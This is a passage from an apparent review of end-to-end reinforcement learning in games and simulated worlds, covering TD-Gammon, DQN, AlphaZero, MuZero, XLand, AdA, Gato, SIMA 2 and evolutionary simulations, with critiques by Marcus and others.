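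Simple arithmetic explains the jump. By the end of the first stage, the model writes out the steps about 25% of the time and gets those answers right. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. Out of 100 answers, 25 are long and correct and about 37 are short and correct, so training only on the correct ones raises the share of long answers to 40%. Each further round doubles the odds of a long answer. Once the share passes a third, writing out the steps becomes the model's most likely behaviour. Starting from 1%, reaching that point would take about six rounds.

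In this experiment, reward made a rare habit common, but people had demonstrated the habit first. Tsilivis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early. In a similar test on multiplying seven-digit numbers, only 10% of the examples included steps. The model never learned from the text to write out the steps, and reinforcement learning did not fix this. Their proof allows demonstrations to be rare, but not exponentially rare. It also assumes that the reward depends on the steps as well as the answer, so only the experiments provide evidence about rewarding the final answer alone.

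Easy examples can take the place of demonstrations. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave a small transformer a list of arrows that formed two separate chains, and a starting point on one of them. The network was not shown how to follow the arrows. It could name points one after another until it named the end of either chain, and it earned a reward if that was the end of the chain it had started on.

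They proved that the network learns to follow the chain step by step if enough of the training examples start near the end. It can then also handle starting points farther away than any it has seen. If every example starts far from the end, learning takes exponentially long. Over a long distance, an untrained network jumps between the chains so often that it is equally likely to finish on either one, even after small improvements, whereas over a short distance a slight tendency to step forward already earns more reward. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a language model on arithmetic problems, though training on only very easy problems also failed.

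This supports emergence, since the network found a procedure that nobody had demonstrated or labelled. The proof assumes that the network starts with a slight preference for stepping forward, but in simulations the result also held when training began from small random weights. The designers still made an important contribution by including both easy and hard examples, much as Shibata's group had done in the multi-room task. Arranging problems by difficulty takes far less knowledge than labelling every step, but it is possible only when a task has easier versions that require the same procedure.

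## Atari and Go: one learning method for many games

A network that learns from reward needs very many attempts. A computer can play a game far faster than a robot can push a box, and the score can serve as the reward. Much of the best-known evidence for end-to-end reinforcement learning therefore comes from games.

### Backgammon

Shibata traces the approach back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers in opposite directions, and can block opposing checkers or send a lone one back to its start. TD-Gammon's network estimated from a position how likely each side was to win, or to win double. The program chose its move by scoring every position it could legally reach. It played both sides, and after each move it adjusted the network's weights using the difference between successive estimates,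 called the TD error.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes early experiments in which a backgammon network received only the number of checkers at each point of the board. A game between players who move at random can last thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 when people play, but it does end, so the network always got a result to learn from. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent and playing safe. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on experts' games.

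The versions of TD-Gammon that challenged champions also used Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which measured things like the strength of a blockade and the risk of a hit. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Version 2.1 also looked ahead to the opponent's reply and had practised much more, so its strength didn't come only from the hand-designed inputs. The program used a formula from the 1970s to decide when to double the stakes. TD-Gammon therefore supports Shibata's view up to an intermediate level of play. Above that, it combined learning with the kind of expert knowledge that Shibata wanted to leave out.

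Other researchers tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers with less success. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) write in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many people concluded backgammon was a special case. The dice push players into new positions without deliberate exploration. They also make the value of a position smoother, a point that Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver raise too. A small change on a backgammon board usually changes each player's chances of winning only a little, whereas moving one chess pawn can turn a win into a loss.

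### From the screen to the joystick

Mnih and colleagues, at DeepMind in London, revived the idea with a deep Q-network, or DQN, that played video games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The later and fuller version works like this:

1. A program shrinks each screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four together, so that a plain layered network can detect movement.
2. Three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones turn this stack into one number for each joystick action, the estimated value of taking it.
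3. The agent takes the action with the highest value, or sometimes a random one. At first every action is random, and the share falls to 10% over the first million frames.
4. The program stores what was on the screen, what the agent did, how the score changed and what came next. This *replay memory* holds the most recent million steps.
5. The program draws 32 steps at random from the memory and uses Q-learning to adjust the weights.

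The replay memory addresses two problems that arise when a network learns from its own play. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order repeats almost the same update many times. The network's current behaviour also determines its training data. If it starts to move mostly left, it will train mostly on the left side of the screen and may get stuck there. Drawing old steps at random mixes many situations and past behaviours, and lets the program use each step several times.

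A further problem is that the network helps to set its own targets, since Q-learning relies on the network's own estimate for the next screen. Raising one estimate tends to raise the estimates for similar screens, including the next one, which raises the target again. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept a second, frozen copy of the network:

target = reward + γ × (highest value of the next screen, according to the frozen copy)

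The program refreshes the copy only at intervals, so the targets stay still long enough for the network to approach them.

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested this version on 49 games. They scaled each score so that random play was 0% and a professional games tester's score was 100%. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and scored above 75% on 29. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while the network had trained on each for about 38 days of playing time. Scores fell when the researchers switched off the replay memory or the frozen copy.

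DQN started with little knowledge of any particular game. The researchers built in convolution and gave it the score, the number of lives left and the number of available actions, but not what each action did. During training, they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores. They chose those settings through informal trials on five games and kept them for the other 44. This tested a general method better than the work of Shibata's group, which had adapted the algorithm and the network to each task.

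### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and destroyed many bricks. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) gives this as an example of a surprisingly far-sighted strategy. Shibata includes "game strategy" among the functions that emerge from end-to-end reinforcement learning, and says it emerged in TD-Gammon, DQN and the Go program AlphaGo.

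The network's estimates suggest that the tunnel was more than luck. In one game they were about 17 while the ball was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and passed 23 once it had. The network had learned to predict the points that a tunnel brings, without any built-in information about tunnels or the ball.

But Breakout makes this strategy unusually easy to find. Every brick earns points, so the agent is rewarded as it digs through the wall, and a ball that breaks through by accident earns many points quickly. DQN did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. The discount factor, 0.99 per decision, also made distant rewards harder to learn from. The agent made 15 decisions per second, so a point a minute away counted for 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about a ten-thousandth, of an immediate point.

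Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

 

DQN is therefore a general method and not a general agent, although Kumaran and Hassabis call it a "general purpose learning agent". (Later researchers did train single agents on many games at once.)

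Scores kept rising, and by 2020 one method had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection. MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019, reached a median score of 2,041% on the human scale after training on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version of MuZero that needed less data reached 731% with about as much play as DQN had.

### Changing the game after training

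The agents earned these scores on the same games they had trained on. Researchers can test what an agent has learned by changing a game and having the agent play it without further training.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, did this with Breakout. They worked at Vicarious, a company with its own alternative to deep reinforcement learning. They compared that alternative with A3C, a well-known actor-critic method from DeepMind. A Schema Network receives a list of objects instead of a picture, learns rules about what causes what, and plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The average scores on the altered games were:

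| Change to Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

If A3C had learned that the paddle controls the ball, raising the paddle a few pixels should have made little difference. But the comparison in the table is weaker than it looks, because Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, against 50 million for DQN, and did not report its score on the unaltered game. Without that score, we can't tell how much of its skill A3C lost.

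In another of their tests, both systems trained until they stopped improving, which avoids the problem of too little training. Hitting bricks of six colours earned a point, and hitting bricks of two other colours lost one. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C favoured neither side and averaged −3.8 points from pictures alone and 1.6 with object information. The scores varied widely from game to game, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

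The researchers assumed that a separate vision system would find and track objects for the Schema Network, and in these experiments they supplied the objects directly. Shibata objects to this sort of interface, but here it helped the system cope with change. The game was also fully predictable, which suited rules of this kind.

### Easier games, lower scores

An agent may fail on an altered game because the new version is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made games easier by changing values in the console's memory while a game was running. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't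 notice.

They tested several kinds of agent, including DQN, on 17 games and about 30 variations. All of the agents did significantly worse overall on the variations than on the original games. They also recruited about 130 people to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15 variations and got worse on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

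In Pong, the clearest case, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learned to use the opponent's paddle to position their own. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after each return, the agents played much worse. Standard tools for showing which parts of the picture affect a network's output had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had appeared to be following the ball.

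The comparison with people puts the agents at a disadvantage. The researchers picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so these failures are not a fair sample of all possible changes. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version, whereas the agents could not, and people already knew what a car is. IMPALA still scored above the human expert level on average across the variations. An agent that watches the opponent's paddle also has not made a mistake by the standard of its training, where the trick earned full reward.

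Still, the Pong result is evidence against a common inference from Atari scores, that an agent which returns the ball must have learned to track it. Blüml and colleagues point out that the result also qualifies the hypothesis that reward is enough. A reward favours whatever works in the training environment, where several different strategies may work equally well.

Defenders of end-to-end learning can reply that the agents trained on too narrow a range of situations. If the opponent in Pong had sometimes stood still during training, watching its paddle would have stopped working. Shibata and Kurizaki took this approach by varying the coloured filter at random, and their network learned to ignore it. Researchers have since built collections of games, such as CoinRun and Procgen, that generate new levels automatically. Blüml and colleagues reply that varied levels do not prevent agents from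 learning the wrong thing. Variation removes a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut depends on, so new backgrounds for Pong would leave the opponent's paddle as useful as before.

Designing the agent around objects also helped somewhat. Agents that received lists of objects coped well with changed colours, and one type lost only about 20% of its score overall, but most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops in score. The Schema Network's success therefore probably owed as much to its causal rules and its planning as to its list of objects.

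### Search in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Board games require more looking ahead than most Atari games, and DeepMind's programs for them combined learning with search. AlphaGo learned partly from games between people, while AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

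AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and puts out two things, a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both. It plays out many imaginary lines from the current position, and at each point picks the move with the highest total of two terms. MuZero's version of the rule is roughly:

average value found so far + 1.25 × network's probability × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

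Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, and the network gives some move a probability of 0.4. If the search has never tried that move, the second term is 1.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 5, and the search will almost certainly try it. After nine visits to that move, the term falls to about 0.5, and whether the search chooses the move again depends more on its results so far. The search therefore concentrates on promising moves but still checks neglected ones.

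The moves that the search visits most are usually better than the ones the network would have chosen alone, so the program uses them as training examples. After each game, it adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the outcome closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which produces better examples for further training.

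This largely avoids the difficulty with long chains of steps. A win or loss after a hundred moves is a weak signal about any one of them, but the search produces a training signal for *every* move. This is a form of intermediate supervision that doesn't require a person to know the right steps. The search does need a way to work out what each imagined move would lead to, and in AlphaZero the programmers provided this by supplying the rules.

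In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. Stockfish relied on expert-designed features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and examined about 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. While playing against itself, AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws.

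AlphaZero's reward depended only on whether it won, drew or lost. Its success strongly supports the idea that one simple reward can produce a great deal of knowledge within a game. Silver and colleagues kept almost all of its settings the same across the three games but trained a separate network for each, so AlphaZero is another general method rather than a single network that plays all three.

### Marcus's case for innate machinery

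DeepMind described this work as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputes that description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats any system's abilities as the product of its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing information, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience and a simple rule for adjusting weights.

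AlphaGo Zero started with a lot built in. Its programmers gave it the rules, the structure of the board and tree search, which nearly every Go program of the previous decade had used. They used convolution, which suits Go because a pattern of stones means much the same in different places. They also used the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection to turn each position into eight training examples. They dropped this step in AlphaZero because chess lacks that symmetry. Marcus points out that someone had to know enough about both games to make that decision.

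Marcus considers DQN closer to a blank slate because it had no rules, no game-specific representation, no symmetries and no search. He suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go and didn't report the failure. He offers no evidence for this, but his guess that DQN would do badly at Go was reasonable. DeepMind researchers wrote in 2019 that methods without a model to plan with were far behind the best methods in chess and Go.

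Marcus also argues that AlphaZero's success shows that its machinery suits two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but gives little reason to expect it to work elsewhere. A person who knows Go can play on a board of another size or try to lose on purpose, while AlphaZero would probably have to start training again. Marcus suggests that general intelligence may need more built-in elements, including representations of objects, places and causes. He admits that this argument is weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically tested which built-in elements help across many kinds of problem.

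The criticism is correct as a description of the system. Tree search is also a module in the full sense, because people designed it separately and fixed what the network passes to it. AlphaZero is therefore poor evidence for Shibata's view that designers should remove such divisions. It fits Sutton's lesson much better, because search and learning are the two general methods Sutton wants people to build in. Marcus and Sutton can agree on what AlphaZero's components are and still disagree about whether a few general components will be enough. That depends on whether a wider range of tasks requires more built-in components.

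### MuZero learns its own model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) partly tested this with MuZero, a system whose search used a learned model in place of the game's rules.

MuZero has three connected parts. The first turns the board or screen into an internal state, which is a set of numbers. The second takes an internal state and an imagined action, and produces the next internal state and the expected reward. The third estimates which moves are good and the likely outcome from any internal state. The search runs entirely on these internal states.

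In training, the program takes a stretch of real play and runs the model forward for five steps, using the actions that were taken. It compares the predicted moves, values and rewards with the moves chosen by the search, the later results and the real rewards, then sends the errors back through all three parts together. The internal states only have to support good predictions. They don't have to look like a chessboard or contain enough information to redraw one. This answers Shibata's complaint about fixed interfaces, because people decided that there would be a model but left training to determine what it represents.

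MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. The same algorithm set new records on Atari. These results count against part of Marcus's case. He had called it indisputable that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more human knowledge, and he expected a system for both board games and video games to need more built-in machinery than a system for either kind alone. MuZero played both kinds and was given less knowledge of the games than AlphaZero.

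| System | Input | Rules used in looking ahead | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | Checker counts and hand-designed features | Supplied | A move and the reply |
| Deep Q-network | Screen pixels | None | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | Board, with Go's symmetries | Supplied | Tree search |
| AlphaZero | Board | Supplied | Tree search |
| MuZero | Board or screen pixels | Learned | Tree search |

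MuZero still used search, the component that Marcus had stressed most. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested its contribution on Ms. Pac-Man by training a similar network with Q-learning and no search. That network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A fully trained MuZero, however, played Atari games well even with almost no search. So in Atari, search was most valuable for training the network, which learned much of what search contributed.

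Other human choices remained. MuZero still received a list of legal moves for the actual position, though not for imagined ones. The researchers used a convolutional network and encoded the board much as in AlphaZero. In chess they supplied the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that the network could predict draws correctly, a choice that required some knowledge of chess. They set the search to 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. They also assumed that an action always has the same effect in the same state, and they left aside games with hidden information, such as poker.

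MuZero still needed a simulator to gain experience, though it no longer used one to plan. Schrittwieser and colleagues hope that learned models will help in real-world settings where no perfect simulator exists. But MuZero completed ten years of play on each Atari game in 12 hours, because many copies of a game can run at once and much faster than normal. A physical robot cannot speed up its practice in this way.

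## One agent trained on many tasks

MuZero could learn chess or Ms. Pac-Man, but it needed a new network for each. Training a single network on many tasks at once might produce a general agent that can also handle new tasks, because a shortcut such as watching the opponent's paddle in Pong usually fails in other games. But a large network could also store a separate skill for every task and fail on new ones. To find out whether an agent can handle new tasks, researchers hold some tasks back from training and test it on those. The test is more informative if the held-back tasks are very different from the training tasks.

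### XLand

In 2021 DeepMind tried training one agent on many tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D playground where a program generates the tasks (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). The program lays out floors and ramps, scatters objects such as cubes and spheres, places up to three players, and gives each player a goal built from relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. Each game lasts 900 steps, and a player earns a point for every step in which its goal is met. These ingredients allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, each playable in a huge number of worlds.

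Most of these tasks are useless to a beginner, because it would never score. The program therefore tried out each proposed task about ten times each with the learning agent and an agent that acted at random. It used the task for training only if the random agent did badly and the learning agent did reliably better but did not already score highly. As the learning agent improved, the tasks that passed this filter became harder. The program thus automated the kind of staging that Shibata's group had done by hand for its multi-room task.

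Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which pushed them to explore. When the researchers removed both this reward scheme and the changing curriculum, an agent starting from scratch learned nothing useful. In a later generation, removing the curriculum alone cut performance on the harder tasks by about 65%.

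The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks held back from training, and it earned some reward in 95% of them. Even a person could not have solved the rest. But earning some reward is a low bar, because one rewarded step out of 900 was enough. The agent also scored at least 82% of the estimated best achievable score on nine-tenths of the test set, which is more informative. The researchers based that estimate on their own trained agents, not on people.

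The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including some that the generator could not have produced. In one, the agent had to reach an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been only a habit of moving things around when nothing else worked, but the agent used the slab as soon as it landed in a helpful position.

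This ability had limits. In one task the agent fell into a chasm and stayed there, because no training world had contained a place that a player couldn't get out of. It also failed when it had to build several ramps or lead another player, who was following it, onto a particular floor.

After thirty minutes of extra training, the agent could do an easier version of the following task. On selected handwritten tasks, it averaged 39% of the highest possible score without extra training and 77% with it. A new network given the same half-hour reached only 9%. This is good evidence for the practical claim because it shows that after broad training, an agent can need much less training to learn new tasks, although the comparison doesn't count the broad training itself.

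Nobody had to choose the individual tasks or their order, but people still wrote the physics, the building blocks and the language of goals. They also built the logic of that language into the network. One part of the network estimated the value of each option in an "either-or" goal separately. Another learned to identify which relations were currently true by training on correct answers from the simulator. The researchers could provide this intermediate supervision only because they had written the goal language.

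### AdA

The XLand agent was always given its goal, and the world always worked the same way. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules that differ from task to task and may be hidden. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. If that rule is hidden, an agent that needs a purple cube has to find it by experiment.

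Their agent, AdA, got several trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world was reset between trials, but the agent's memory was not. Training adjusted the weights to earn more reward over the whole series, so a network that used early trials to learn about the task did better than one that repeated itself. During testing the weights stayed fixed, and any improvement had to come from what the network had stored in memory. In other words, AdA had acquired a way of learning that nobody wrote, which is a more general emergent function than any on Shibata's list. (The researchers call this training method meta-reinforcement learning.)

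The new version of XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion. On 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, its score improved with more trials in over 80% of cases. Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 handwritten tasks. The typical score rose about as quickly for AdA as for the people, though the people complained of lag while playing. In one task, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently in later trials.

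People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever comes up in XLand. AdA had trained on at most six trials per task, and it stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the researchers trained it on up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour.

The result also depended on several design choices. Choosing training tasks at random gave much worse results than either of two automatic curricula. A plain recurrent network, the kind Shibata's group used, could not adapt in this setting, but it nearly matched a transformer once it had an attention mechanism for looking up earlier moments. In a two-player version, a large network trained from scratch did worse than one about a tenth its size, but overtook it when first trained to imitate the smaller network. The small network had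 learned from reward, so no human demonstrations were involved, but researchers had to discover that the large network needed this imitation stage.

AdA is a general agent within XLand. Most of its test tasks were new arrangements of familiar parts, and its failure with the tool suggests it was much less capable when a task required something the generator rarely produced.

### Gato

DeepMind's Gato covered a much wider range of activities but learned in a simpler way. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained one network on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They converted everything into tokens, the numbered units that a language model reads and writes. Each word fragment, button press or image patch became one token, and they rounded each joint reading to one of 1,024 levels. A transformer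 with 1.2 billion weights then learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action.

Gato learned by imitation rather than by trial and error. For most of the control tasks, it was trained on recordings of a separate specialist agent that had learned the task by reinforcement learning. At the start of a control task, it usually also received part of a successful demonstration showing what to do. Gato therefore shows that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but it does not show whether a single network could discover them from reward.

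Gato scored more than half as well as the specialists on over 450 of the 604 tasks, counting random play as zero. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari matched or beat the average human on 44, so at this size, training on the other tasks seems to have made Gato somewhat worse at Atari.

Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of training. A demonstration of a new task was too long to fit in Gato's context, the stretch of tokens it can take in at once, so they gave it further training on a limited number of demonstrations. They used a smaller version of Gato to save computing power, and compared several kinds of earlier training:

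| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Training on all the data helped most; text and images alone did not help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Training on all the data was slightly better than related tasks alone; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Related tasks alone were enough; text and images alone also helped |
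| Boxing on Atari | No benefit; an untrained network did better |

Earlier training therefore helped when the new task resembled something in the data. Boxing was one of dozens of Atari games, but Reed and colleagues think its images looked too different from the others for any learning to transfer.

The robot arm gave better results. Without further training, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a system trained only on stacking, though it succeeded only 24.5% of the time on one set of shapes and 66.5% on another. In Gato's training data, the robot always put a red block on a blue one. The researchers then recorded 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, which took under three hours, and trained Gato on them along with some simulated ones. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network that learned the new task from scratch. Gato's earlier training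 did transfer to the new task, but people still had to demonstrate it.

### "The Game is Over"

Soon after Gato appeared, Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, tweeted, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory. Tristan Greene, a technology editor, disagreed in a 2022 essay for Undark, arguing that a general intelligence should be able to get its own data and work things out from very little of it, whereas models like Gato only draw inferences from what people have supplied. On this view, Gato was an impressive way to fake general intelligence. Marcus, who had criticised DeepMind's claims about AlphaZero, also thought something fundamental was missing.

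Gato's results only partly supported de Freitas. Reed and colleagues compared networks of three sizes. The larger ones did better on the training tasks and needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to simulated stacking, but these results don't show that size alone would have helped with boxing. The tweet was also less extreme than its slogan, because it included better memory and efficiency, which take new ideas as well as more computing power.

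Greene's criticism describes Gato's training accurately, but it doesn't apply to transformers in general. Within a year, AdA, a transformer-based agent, was collecting its own data and working out hidden rules from a few short trials. Much larger transformers trained mainly on text have since become far more capable than Gato, which supports de Freitas's view, although people supplied that training data too.

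### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial video games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The first, from 2024, could follow short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini, Google's language and vision model. The team trained it on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

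The team then tested SIMA 2 in two games that this training had left out, Minecraft and ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, the first SIMA completed tasks in two of 50 categories and SIMA 2 did so in 26, though this doesn't mean that SIMA 2 succeeded in half of its attempts. On a sample of the tasks, people who had never played these games succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team warns against reading much into the comparison between people and the agent, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

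These games were much less familiar to the agent than a new XLand task would have been to AdA, since they had their own menus, rules and appearance. But they were not completely new. Gemini had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from the web. ASKA is a better test because it came out only in 2024, though it still shares activities such as gathering wood and crafting tools with the training games. SIMA 2 also navigated realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that turns a description into an interactive world. The team reports examples from these scenes but no success rate.

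Gemini's knowledge was not enough without practice in acting. Two Gemini models without the extra training succeeded only 3.2% and 7.0% of the time on the training games. After the extra training, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test. The team calls this loss minor, but the network still lost some of its old skills in gaining new ones.

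SIMA 2 could also keep learning in ASKA without human demonstrations. A Gemini model watched the agent's attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose over several rounds until all of them passed 50, the threshold for success. Since Gemini supplied the scores for both training and measuring progress, part of the gain may come from behaviour that Gemini overrates. In the full version, Gemini also proposes the tasks, so people no longer have to write a goal or a reward for each new game. They still provide the scoring instructions, and both Gemini and SIMA 2 depend on vast amounts of human text and play.

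### Generating the environments

Before XLand, researchers had noticed that a varied environment could partly replace a carefully designed reward. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports that simulated bodies with simple rewards learned to jump, crouch and turn when they trained on varied terrain. The researchers didn't have to design a reward for each skill, which would have been hard, but they still had to design the terrain.

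In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers invent dozens or hundreds of building blocks and then somehow combine them. On the other, which Clune proposes, they build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns the network's structure, the learning method and the training environments. Like Sutton, Clune points out that learned systems have replaced hand-designed ones in the past. He also argues that this is the only route known to work, because evolution produced human intelligence.

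Clune thinks the environments are the hardest part. Self-play gives an agent ever stronger opponents, but its environment stays the same, so no amount of virtual soccer will teach it to write poetry. Rewarding intelligence directly doesn't work either. Selecting bacteria by their IQ scores would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero until they were about as clever as a child. Clune would rather have an algorithm keep inventing new challenges along with agents that can meet them, in the hope that general intelligence eventually appears among those agents. In nature, one species similarly creates opportunities for others, as when gazelles made it possible for cheetahs to exist and cheetahs provided a home for new microbes.

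XLand partly carried out the proposal. Its curriculum adapted to the agent, but it could only choose from tasks that could be assembled from human-made building blocks, and the chasm was not one of those tasks. Combining SIMA 2 with Genie 3 comes closer to the proposal because a learned model also generates the world, but people supplied that model's training data.

Even Clune's full proposal requires some design by researchers. He expects them to provide at least the basic materials of the networks at first. Several of the search methods he favours also need a measure of which differences between behaviours are interesting. Countless settings of a robot's network weights make it fall over immediately, and an algorithm that treated each one as a discovery would never make progress. Clune also accepts that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and leaves open how to get the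 same effect with much less.

### Evolution without a set objective

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, a 2025 study from Harvard's Kempner Institute by Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, removes the reward. The study filled a simulated grid with agents that need water, energy and a substance called biomass. An agent that gathers enough can copy itself, with small random changes to the copy's network weights. Agents die of thirst, hunger, attacks or old age. They don't learn during their lifetimes, so their networks change only through mutation and selection. The largest runs had more than 60,000 agents on over a million squares.

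On maps with sea and land, the agents that started inland soon died for lack of water, while those in the sea multiplied. Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland for food and return to the water. Agents without one were much worse at this. Agents that could see nearby squares evolved better foraging and attacking. These behaviours appeared more reliably in large worlds. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out by an early accident.

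The study removes the need to state a goal, which Vamplew and colleagues had identified as a serious difficulty. But its rules for survival and copying act much like a reward. Agents that gather more resources have more descendants, so the population gets better at gathering. Silver and colleagues would expect this if reproductive success counts as a reward. A researcher who wanted some other ability would have to redesign the world so that the ability helped agents survive.

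Bejjani and colleagues also decided what the agents could sense and do. They provided separate actions for eating, attacking and reproducing, much as Shibata and Goto had given their agent a "capture" action. The ability to attack was therefore built in, though when to use it had to evolve. The long trips depended heavily on the compass, so the researchers deserve part of the credit for them.

The networks were also tiny and had no memory, so the agents could react to what they sensed but not remember a route. The agents were nowhere near general intelligence, and the work did not aim to produce it. Walsman wants to know which conditions particular behaviours need, and hopes that larger simulations will produce something comparable to an octopus or a bird. He does not yet know whether that would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one. In the second case, people would still have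 to work out the design.

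## Robots and cars that learn from camera to control

Unlike a simulated agent, a robot or car has to practise in real time, and some of its mistakes break things or hurt people. Shibata's argument was about machines with bodies, so robots and cars are the most direct test of whether learning can handle every step from sensors to motors.

### A van and a robot arm

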